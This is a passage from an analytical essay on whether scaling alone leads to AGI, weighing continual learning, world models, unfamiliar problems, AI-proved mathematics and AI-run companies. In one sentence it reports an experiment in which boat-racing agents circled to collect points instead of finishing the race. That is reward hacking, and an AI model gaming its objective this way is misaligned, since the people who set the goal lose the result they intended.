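It is also hard to test Lindy's law against history. Someone applying it in 1977, ten years after multi-layer networks, would have expected the next advance by about 1987. The advance came in 2010, but the rule gives a 23 percent chance of a wait that long, which is not low enough to refute it. Alexander treats the rule's estimate as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI systems are starting to help them. Those are fair reasons to expect a shorter wait.

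A more serious problem is that the estimate covers *any* advance as important as transformers. If AGI needs a particular one, such as a way to keep learning from experience, the next big advance could be something else. If there is a 50 percent chance that it is the right one, the chance that it provides the missing idea within three years is 12.5 percent, not 25 percent. AGI might also need two new ideas.

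Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would not have to start from nothing. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and he says companies spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a laboratory that found a better method in 2030 could quickly use it to train a brain-sized model. If scaling stops working, he expects only a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have. But this fits poorly with a median wait of nine years, and he also says the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while the old one still brings gains. If they don't, they may have few well-tested proposals when they need them.

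How much a new method could benefit from existing chips and data also depends on what it needs. A better way to train on existing text could use both almost immediately, while a method that learns by doing a job for months could use the chips but would still take months to train.

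## The case that a further idea is needed

Most people who make this case accept that scaling works, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that it will stop working soon. But they doubt that scaling can ever supply certain abilities, as did most researchers in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They usually name one of four: learning from experience and retaining it, understanding the physical world, handling unfamiliar problems, or producing new ideas.

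### Learning from experience and retaining it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the era of scaling with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. He calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and thinks the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His main complaint is that models generalize much worse than people, who need far less practice to become good at something. The faster progress in pretraining in 2026 does not refute him, and if research contributed at least as much to it as size did, he was partly right about where the gains would come from.

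Driving, LeCun's example in his reply to Musk, shows how much less practice a person can need than an AI. Transformer's writer had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, which is about 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions of miles in simulation. This comparison overstates the gap, because Waymo's cars could already drive when they covered most of that distance, and they have to meet a higher standard than a learner's test. But even a thousandth of Waymo's 200 million miles would be more than a hundred times what the learner drove.

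Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models learn from the wrong source. His essay "The Bitter Lesson", which supporters of scaling often cite, argues that general methods using a lot of computation usually beat building in human knowledge by hand. R&D World reports that he has since praised Gary Marcus for arguing "again and again, for the limitations of LLMs" (large language models), and presents this as a reversal. His position may have changed less than that suggests, because the essay favours systems that find things out for themselves, and a model trained on human text depends on what people have already found out.

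Sutton's former student David Silver is trying to build the alternative. Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, and in April he raised over $1 billion for a company called Ineffable Intelligence. He wants agents to become superhuman through trial and error, without imitating human data. His best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

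AlphaZero learned from its own experience, but it played about 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. Silver's approach therefore doesn't obviously solve Sutskever's problem. Chess also has exact rules that a computer can simulate and a clear result. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, and learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A company's goals are much harder to score than a race, and Ineffable has no product yet to show how it would handle them.

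Retaining what an agent learns is a separate problem. A language model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed after training, so an agent that uses the model must store new information elsewhere. It can keep recent events in its context, the text the model reads each time it produces a token. It can also write notes to a file, which Greg Brockman of OpenAI regards as good enough if the agent adapts.

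Suppose an agent in an office job reads and writes about 500,000 tokens a day. A context of a million tokens holds two days of work. Over a year of 250 working days, the agent goes through 125 million tokens, so notes summarizing the year have to leave out more than 99 percent to fit into its context. The agent can look up the rest in its files, but only if it realizes that something there is relevant.

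An agent can easily record facts in its notes, such as a customer's address or the house style for invoices. Skills are harder to write down. In the 1970s, AI researchers asked doctors how they recognized bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of rules. The resulting program lacked any expertise that the doctors could not put into words. An agent's notes have the same weakness, although the model that reads them can fill in far more than a 1970s program could.

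The alternative is to update the weights, which can make a network lose old abilities as it gains new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, suppose a toy network has a single weight w, and its error is (w − 1)² on an old task and (w − 3)² on a new one. If the network has learned the old task, training only on the new one moves w from 1 to 3 and raises the old task's error from 0 to 4. A large network has enough weights to do both tasks well, but ordinary training on the new task includes nothing to preserve performance on the old one.

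*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as its own teacher to reduce forgetting. The teacher is the model with a worked example in its context, and the student is the same model without the example, which learns to respond as the teacher would. Because the teacher's answers stay close to what the model would have written, training changes less of what it already knows. In the experiments, one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. An agent could in principle work from notes during the day and train what it had learned into its weights at night.

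In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) had a model update some of its weights while it read a long text. The model predicted the text about as well as a standard transformer that could look back at every word, and it ran 2.7 times as fast on 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at retrieving a specific detail from the text. Weights seem better suited to storing the gist of a text, and the context window to storing exact details, so an agent that learns on the job may well need both.

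These experiments suggest that continual learning could be achieved through a series of engineering improvements, but they covered only a few tasks or one long document. A fair test would put an agent in an unfamiliar job for several months, once with notes alone and once with regular weight updates. It would then compare how quickly the agent stopped making mistakes in each case with how quickly a new employee did.

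### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks language models also lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that an agent can use to predict what its actions will do. His proposed remedy is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). An ordinary video generator predicts the next frame pixel by pixel. A JEPA first compresses each frame into a list of numbers, its representation, and then predicts the next representation. In its simplest form with actions, training reduces the error

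‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖².

x is the current frame, a is the action, y is the next frame, E is the network that compresses frames, and P is the network that makes predictions. If a car drives past a tree, a pixel predictor has to predict how every leaf will move. A JEPA can omit the leaves from its representation and keep the car's position. It can also reach zero error without learning anything, by giving every frame the same representation, so designers have to add a mechanism to prevent this.

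An agent can plan with such a model by predicting the representation that each of several action sequences would lead to, then picking the sequence whose result is closest to the representation of its goal. Researchers at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reports that a robot using it could pick up and place objects it had never seen 65 to 80 percent of the time. The 62 hours of robot recordings are impressively few, though the million hours of video are much more than a child gets.

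LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models that take actions into account, and hopes they will eventually cover more than physical objects. Office work involves cause and effect too. To enter a new market, for example, someone has to break the goal into steps and predict the result of each. If unreliable planning over many steps comes from a poor grasp of cause and effect, LeCun's idea matters even for definitions of AGI that exclude physical work.

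Two older experiments bear on whether a network can acquire a world model just by predicting the next token. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves in Othello, a board game, without giving it the rules or a board. They then trained a second, simple network that could identify which pieces were on which squares from the first one's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. So the model was using something like an internal board to predict moves.

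In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models gave valid turns almost every time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from one model's answers contained streets that do not exist and some that would have to pass over others. When they closed 1 percent of the streets, forcing the model to find detours, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

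The results can be reconciled, because a model needs to represent only as much of the world as its training rewards, just as a driver who always takes the usual route can get by without a map. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on random journeys formed better maps than those trained on efficient ones, presumably because random journeys cover streets that efficient ones miss. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a world model, but good predictions on familiar cases don't show that it has done so. Both experiments used small models trained on one kind of data, so neither shows much about the systems of late 2026.

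World models have many gaps too. Transformer reports that agents can spend only a few minutes in the environments that Google's Genie 3 generates, and can do little more than walk around and jump. The start-up World Labs says such scenes, including its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is", so a city that looks perfect from above can fall apart when someone drives through it. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, compares today's general ones to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To improve world models, start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

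LeCun's side also expects to need scale, applied to different data and a different prediction target. The two approaches have not yet had a fair comparison. Language models have been trained on far more text than first-person video or records of physical actions, and no one has trained a JEPA with anything like the resources behind GPT-6 Astra. LeCun is right that current systems handle objects badly, but the cause could be the method or a shortage of suitable data.

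### Unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail on problems outside the range of their training. In one of his early examples, a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which all end in 0. When it is then given an odd number, such as 1011, it changes the last digit to 0. A person would see that the rule is to copy the whole number, but the network has only learned a separate pattern for each digit.

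In a 2025 lecture that R&D World summarized, Marcus listed newer failures, including image models that mislabelled the parts of an elephant and drew dangerous wiring diagrams. He thinks the cause is structural and that the mind consists of different parts that work in different ways. He therefore favours hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, and specialized ones such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Defenders of scaling can answer that a model trained on nearly everything people have written encounters few problems outside the range of its training. Such broad training makes the model more useful, but it also makes Marcus's claim hard to test, because a tester has to find a problem that is really new.

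François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, designed ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. Each game takes place on a grid of coloured cells, and the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Each game's later levels add complications, so a player who has understood the rules early can build on them. Chollet proposes to close the gap with program synthesis, in which a neural network guides a search for short programs that explain what the player has seen.

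The score depends on how many actions the player needs as well as on whether it wins. Under the rule that ARC Prize published when it launched the test in March 2026, a completed level earns

(H/A)², up to a maximum of 1,

where H is the number of actions in a human benchmark and A is the number the AI took. If the human benchmark is 20 actions, an AI that needs 40 earns 25 percent, and one that needs 200 earns 1 percent. An AI that stumbles on the solution after trying everything gets almost nothing, which helps to explain why the best models scored below 1 percent at the launch.

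GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 percent on the standard setup is hard to interpret because different patterns of play could produce it. If Astra finished every level equally efficiently, it needed about 1.26 times as many actions as the benchmark. It would get the same score if it matched the benchmark on levels worth 62.7 percent of the total and failed the others. The first pattern would suggest that Astra is slightly slow to learn, and the second that it sometimes cannot learn the rules at all.

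The same model scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning, which favours the first reading. Most of the 37 points missing from the lower score were probably lost because Astra forgot its ideas about the game, and few because it couldn't form them. Without its earlier reasoning, Astra was like a player who has to work out again after every move why they pressed the last button. The higher score also shows that text in the context can substitute for a weight update within a single game, but not whether it could do so over a year.

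Which score matters depends on the question. A tester who wants to know whether Astra is better than another company's model should give both the same harness, as the standard setup does. But a tester who wants to know whether current methods can handle unfamiliar problems should judge the whole system, because a harness that retains reasoning is as much a part of current methods as the model is, and people are also allowed to remember their reasoning.

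The higher score could be misleading if the harness's programmers had built in advice about this type of game, because some of the credit for adapting would then belong to them. Testers could check by running a much weaker model in the same harness. If the weaker model still scored close to zero, the ability would have to come mainly from Astra. Testers could also use the harness for a different kind of unfamiliar task and see whether the advantage persisted.

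Rapid progress on the test also gives developers a reason to practise for it. They can generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, which makes the test's games more familiar. Even so, sceptics could measure failure on unfamiliar problems better than any other gap, and current methods closed most of that gap on Chollet's own test within six months. The remaining doubt is about situations without fixed rules or a definite way to win.

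### New ideas

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, argues that language models can never produce anything truly new. He told Transformer that a model is like "a very, very dense net" whose holes shrink with more data and parameters but never disappear. He thinks people came up with ideas such as number and entropy by continually revising a web of concepts in their minds. A trained model, he argues, can only recombine what it has stored because its architecture and weights are fixed. His company, Unreasonable Labs, therefore combines language models with symbolic procedures.

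The company's demonstration does little to prove the point. Its system proposed a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Two journalists gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and it produced something similar that they thought looked passable. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

Mathematics provides a much better test. People have tried to solve its famous problems for generations, so the answers can't simply be in the training data, and software can check a proof. These are the most important results of autumn 2026:

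| Result | Human role | State of checking in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an external force (OpenAI, September) | Chose the problem and directed the agents | Lean accepted the formal proof, but the written proof differs from it |
| Euler without a force (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, November) | Worked with AI and produced a readable proof | Formalized in Lean |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | Worked with AI on the proof | No reported outside check, and a numerical certificate was still missing |
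| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, November) | Chose the approach and a promising setting | Lean specialists certified the statement and the proof |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

- **u** is the fluid's velocity at each point, and **p** is its pressure.
- **(u · ∇)u** describes how the fluid carries its own motion along. This can concentrate the motion in a small region.
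- **νΔu** is friction within the fluid, which smooths the motion out. Without it (ν = 0), these are the Euler equations.
- **f** is an external force.

The open question was whether concentration can overcome friction and make a smooth flow reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blow-up. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and it accepts an example of blow-up with a smooth external force. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes OpenAI's example. The fluid starts at rest, and the force creates a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. The vortex's core shrinks and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

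About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, producing around 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated that this cost $6 million to $10 million. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours on the formal version in Lean, according to the company's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents.

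How much of the strategy came from people is disputed. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already close to a solution, and were using several companies' models. They were extending a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Tao (2026) explained when the pair released their first results. The method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, and the slower motion amplifies each correction until it takes over just in time for the next. Buckmaster told NPR he believed that OpenAI had been tipped off about their approach. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. The September proof is strong evidence that AI can carry out a very long argument, but until mathematicians have compared the arguments in detail,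 it is weaker evidence that AI can find the strategy on its own.

*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a related paper on fluid in a porous material, is unusually specific about who did what. The mathematicians used Claude to identify the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduce it. They supplied the ideas for adapting it, and left the delicate work of tracking constants and much of the writing to Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The AI systems' contribution resembles the work of a very strong research assistant.

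The Lean proof has convinced most mathematicians that OpenAI's theorem is true, but it does not show that the 166-page written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed how a Lean proof can differ from the written proof it is meant to formalize. They gave Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The statement is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of the correct value, 1. Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a different proof from the one the researchers had supplied.

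Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. In one step, the written version bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They do not claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

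On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge announced blow-up for Navier–Stokes *without* an external force. This result was stronger than the September theorem but less certain. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted that their 79-page paper depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's announcements by how well mathematicians had digested them. He put the corresponding result for the Euler equations first, which has both a human-readable proof and a Lean version.

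The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the usual estimate. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, but there are infinitely many, so no amount of checking could prove it.

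Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. Once he had steered the work to a promising setting, Claude did much of the inventing. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alpöge singles out one step. Mathematicians had long been able to prove a version of the hypothesis for certain other number systems, using a function that vanishes several times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because they can't be differentiated. Claude suggested imitating the repeated vanishing with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and making the chain √X steps long when counting primes up to X. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians.

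Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean specialists ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been proven unable to accept a false argument. Specialists also confirmed that the statement at the top of the code is the Riemann hypothesis, which was necessary because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay institute still lists the problem as open because its prize requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

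Mathematicians are still far from fully understanding the proof. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The 76,000-line version, which VentureBeat credits to Luke Sernau and collaborators and Mowshowitz credits to Anthropic and Claude, is still much too long for most mathematicians to absorb quickly.

In a March 2026 interview, before the proof, Terence Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that the Riemann hypothesis needed a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the interview. If Tao was right, Alpöge and Claude together produced something new, and Alpöge attributes at least one crucial part to Claude. Cao could reply that theta lifts and the older proof were both in the training data, so Claude only recombined them.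 But mathematicians also recombine existing ideas, and Cao's image of a net gives no way to tell a recombination from a new idea, so no result could count against his view.

Other results needed much less human guidance. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, and the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. People still chose the problems, and the model failed to produce a publishable result on most of them.

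The evidence is weaker outside mathematics. In November, an OpenAI physicist used Astra to develop a proposed quantum theory of gravity, which other physicists are contesting. Lean cannot check whether a theory describes nature. The lack of an automatic check could also limit how far mathematical ability carries over to other tasks. *Understanding AI* suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. This is quite plausible, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can grade the answer.

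These achievements also began with a question people had already asked. Riemann's contribution in 1859 was to see that the primes were connected to the zeros of a function, and Cao's examples, number and entropy, are concepts of that kind. Proving theorems doesn't test whether an AI would have come up with such concepts. A fairer test would be to give a model only what scientists knew up to some date and see whether it proposed concepts that later proved useful.

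### Whether one or two big ideas are missing

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. In a recent podcast quoted by Transformer, he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". He also put the chance that "there's still one or two big ideas left that need to be cracked" at about 50 percent. Companies seem to be preparing for both possibilities. OpenAI's president says text models will go all the way to AGI, but the company recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

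An estimate of 50 percent doesn't require much confidence in any particular gap. If each of the four gaps has an independent one-in-six chance of needing a big new idea, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52 percent.

The evidence of 2026 should lower that estimate, though more for some gaps than for others. Current methods have made large gains on unfamiliar problems and new ideas, at least where the rules are fixed and a computer can check the answer. If the same person cuts the chance for each of those two gaps to one in twenty, the total falls to 37 percent. If their definition of AGI excludes physical skills, they might also drop the physical world from the list, which lowers the total to 25 percent. Dropping it probably goes too far, because LeCun's argument about cause and effect applies to office work too.

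The chances are not really independent either, because a system that learned efficiently from experience might also use that ability to understand physical objects and unfamiliar workplaces. A single idea could therefore close several gaps. If such an idea is needed, Scott Alexander's argument that it could arrive within a few years still applies. Most of the remaining 25 percent comes from learning on the job, and the published experiments on that are still much shorter than a job.

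## Whether running a company is a separate milestone

An AI that learned on the job would be closer to AGI and also better at running a company. The two could still be separate achievements. People who call level five a separate milestone can mean any of these claims:

- **It differs in definition.** A system could be AGI without being able to run a company, or the reverse.
- **It comes later.** AI-run companies will arrive some time after AGI.
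- **It needs its own breakthrough.** Running a company takes a new idea that AGI does not.

### Testing the three claims

AGI and level five are different milestones. Most adults could not run a company, but we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. An AI that met Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult, might still fail to keep a bakery solvent. Conversely, a car park can run on narrow programs. One reads number plates, another adjusts the price to demand, a third takes payments, and a chatbot answers complaints. Together they do most of the daily work of a small business, but none of them could learn a different job.

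Under more demanding definitions of AGI, running a company is less of a separate milestone. If AGI has to match people at all tasks, it has to match good chief executives too. It seems to follow that copies of it could do everything a company does, because a company consists of jobs, including the job of coordinating the others.

One problem with this inference is that a job may change when every colleague is a copy of the same model. Suppose three people check a contract, and each has a 10 percent chance of missing a certain error. If their mistakes are independent, the error gets past all three one time in 1,000. Three copies of one model may all miss it for the same reason. In the worst case, the error gets through one time in ten, and the second and third checks add nothing. Using models from different developers would help, though those models have learned from much of the same text.

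Timing matters more for what to expect than a difference in definition, since almost any two abilities differ by definition. Which milestone comes first depends on the organization. An AI-run car park could easily come before AGI, while an AI-run carmaker would probably come after it. The ability to run a company also takes longer to confirm. An AI can sit an exam in an afternoon, but showing that it can run a company for two years takes two years outside a simulation. Even if one model had both general intelligence and the ability to run a company, people would recognize the latter later.

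Human history suggests that creating organizations doesn't require a separate breakthrough in intelligence. Anatomically modern humans lived for well over 100,000 years before they created companies, which they did by inventing contracts, bookkeeping and corporate law, not by evolving better brains. AI agents' training data includes descriptions of all these inventions. But the people who invented companies could already learn from experience and remember who had cheated them, which current agents can do only partly.

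### Steering a company and doing tasks

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a test in which an AI runs a simulated software start-up, explains why managing a company differs from the tasks that agents already do well. In a typical short task, the agent has a clear goal and soon finds out how it did. For example, a coding agent changes a program, and the tests pass or fail. A manager has to choose what to work on and may not learn for months whether the choice was right. The paper lists four demands of managing a company: planning far ahead under uncertainty, getting information from noisy surroundings, adapting to change, and coordinating many moving parts toward one goal.

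For example, a company that cuts customer support saves money at once, but the cancellations and damage to its reputation come later. By then, the company may also have raised its prices, and a competitor may have improved its product. The manager cannot observe customers' satisfaction directly, and has to work out from complaints and cancellations which of these changes drove people away.

Noise can make this very slow. Suppose the company wants to know whether a higher price raises monthly cancellations from 5 to 6 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance level, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, it needs about

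(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.05 · 0.95 + 0.06 · 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,100

customers at each price for a month. With 1,000 customers at each price, the experiment would take about eight months. A manager could run it only twice in the 500 days that CEO-Bench simulates, whereas a coding agent can get thousands of test results in a day. More intelligence would help in choosing the experiment, but it would not remove the noise, so even a brilliant manager often has to act without knowing.

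This is a good argument that level five takes more than level three, the ability to act for a user, but a weaker one that level five differs from AGI. Chen and colleagues use the start-up to test general abilities. Ordinary adults plan ahead, adapt and act on weak evidence when they raise children or change careers, and it would be hard to call an AI general if it couldn't do these things. The argument may therefore show that AGI is further away than results on short tasks suggest, rather than that company-running AI comes after AGI.

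An AI can also do well in a simulated business without being general. In CEO-Bench, a program that follows fixed rules outperformed every language model tested. In *CEO Arena* (2026), where AI-run companies compete in the same market, another fixed policy came fourth out of nine. *CEO Arena* selected that policy by searching through 75 simulated worlds, so much of the learning took place before the company opened, through repeated trials that real owners can't run in their own markets. Fixed rules may be enough for a business whose conditions stay within a known range, but they are little help when a new technology makes the product obsolete.

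### Companies made of copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects automated companies to benefit mostly from having many AI workers. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argues that people pay too much attention to how smart individual models will be and overlook "the collective advantages AIs will have" from being digital. Developers can copy, combine and distil them (train one model to imitate another). In the company he imagines, all the workers and managers are AIs.

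A growing company with one excellent manager may need many years to train another, while an AI company could start a thousand copies of its manager and pay only for the computation. The copies would already know how the company works. They might also coordinate more easily. In a group of n people, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might need to talk, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Human companies deal with this through hierarchies, in which each layer passes on only part of what it knows, whereas AI workers could all consult the same complete record.

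Both advantages have limits. If a thousand agents each read and write 500,000 tokens a day, they process 500 million tokens in total, 500 times what fits in a million-token context. They would need summaries, and probably specialists to write them, so the company would again have something like departments and reports. Copying an agent also duplicates only what it already knows. Agents can share a new fact in a note, but sharing a new skill requires a kind of lasting learning that researchers have so far demonstrated only in small experiments. Patel's company therefore depends partly on this kind of learning, which critics of scaling think is still missing.

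Experiments also show that more agents aren't always better. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, from December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which agents can divide up and do in parallel, a team with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Teams also tended to help little or hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

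With a fixed amount of computation, every message between agents leaves less for the work. Patel's company could use much more computation, so these results don't refute him, but they count against the idea that adding agents is enough. In a company, twenty agents can research twenty markets at once, but choosing a market, raising the money and building the product have to happen in order. The 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem show that a very large group can make progress on a single goal, but people had chosen that goal, and a computer could check the proof.

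Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that economic transformation depends on agents crossing thresholds in coordination as well as on their individual skills. A toy calculation shows why coordination could matter so much. Suppose a project has ten stages, an agent gets each stage right with probability s, and each of the nine handovers passes on everything the next agent needs with probability q. The whole project succeeds with probability

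P = s¹⁰ · q⁹.

If each agent completes its stage with probability s = 0.99 and each handover succeeds with probability q = 0.9, the project succeeds 35 percent of the time. Making every agent perfect at its own stage raises this only to 39 percent, while improving the handovers to 0.99 raises it to 83 percent. A test of individual agents would measure s but not q. On this account, level five could come after AGI without a separate breakthrough, because developers would still have to work out how to organize agents that were individually good enough.

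### Whether level five lies beyond AGI

A critic of OpenAI's scale argued in 2024 that its upper levels describe superintelligence rather than human-level AI. The critic drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between minds that are faster than human ones, minds that are better in quality, and collective superintelligence, which combines many smaller minds. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, get it certified and build hundreds of them a year, which no one could do alone. An AI that did all of the manufacturer's work would be far more capable than any individual.

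The conclusion doesn't follow from Bostrom's own definition, though. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for a system whose performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", and he counts existing companies as collective intelligences. An AI that only matched an aircraft manufacturer therefore wouldn't qualify, even though it would be superhuman compared with a single engineer. Google DeepMind's levels compare AI with individuals, so the same AI could reach the top of that scale without being a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

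The argument fails for small organizations, since many grocery shops, taxi firms and small factories have no employees with doctorates. The critic also used such businesses to question the order of the levels, since an AI might be able to run a taxi firm before it could invent anything. On this view, the five levels are different uses of AI, and developers might reach them in almost any order. OpenAI's order makes more sense for large companies that compete on technology, because a carmaker that never develops anything new will eventually lose its customers.

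### What counts as one system

Whether running a company is a separate milestone from AGI also depends on what counts as a single AI system. The system might be one model, many copies of that model, or a mixture of models and ordinary software.

In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that developers could build many AI services instead of one general agent. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others might help to develop new services. Together they could cover an ever-wider range of tasks, although no single service would have general ability or pursue broad goals of its own.

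Nenad Tomašev, Simon Osindero and three colleagues at Google DeepMind call a similar possibility "Patchwork AGI". According to a Russian news report, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026), they think a network of specialized agents could solve problems too hard for any one of them by dividing the work and checking one another's results. It might also cost less than using one large model for everything. Shared protocols already let agents find tools and send one another requests. The researchers admit there is no convincing evidence yet of a network with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and that AGI may arrive as a single model instead.

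Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, also expect that AGI may take the form of societies of agents. They write that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude" (quoted in Neely, 2026, *Agent networks*), because several models, memories and tools temporarily combine to form it. In a modest sense this is already true. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, and if the harness is part of the system, it is hard to see why a second model could not also be part of it.

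But without some limit, the whole AI industry would count as one system, and AGI would arrive as soon as its products collectively covered enough human work. A mixture can reasonably be counted as one system if it can take on an unfamiliar task, choose which parts to use, and detect when none is suitable, all without a person's help. The car park software fails this test because somebody has to find and install another program if the owner decides to add a car wash. A mixture that found or trained the missing part by itself would pass.

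One could then object that all the generality is in whatever does the choosing, so a patchwork AGI is really one general model with many tools. In a passage that Neely quotes, Bratton and colleagues instead place the network's intelligence in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold", and not in any one agent. Similarly, an old company's procedures can keep working after every founder has left. Their view is plausible for routine work, but less so when something happens that the procedures do not cover. If Bratton and colleagues are right, the first AGI could itself be a kind of organization. The two milestones would then overlap in definition, although a general network of agents might still be bad at business.

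Tomašev and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict the behaviour of such a network from its parts. They therefore want testers to assess groups of agents as well as individual models. If AGI emerged from a network, tests of one model at a time could miss it.

### Companies that mix people and AI

Most companies are likely to combine people and AI for some time before any company runs without people. Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, who work at OpenAI, describe this period in an essay that appeared on the company's blog, OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*, on October 28, 2026. Asirvatham and Mokski, in *The future of the firm*, stress that the views are their own. The essay contains no new data, and its characters are invented, but it shows several ways in which AI could come to do a company's work. A Korean summary, *AI는 조직도의 아래, 옆, 사이 중 어디로 들어올까* (2026), sets out the three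 scenarios:

| Position of the AI | Who introduces it | Example | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
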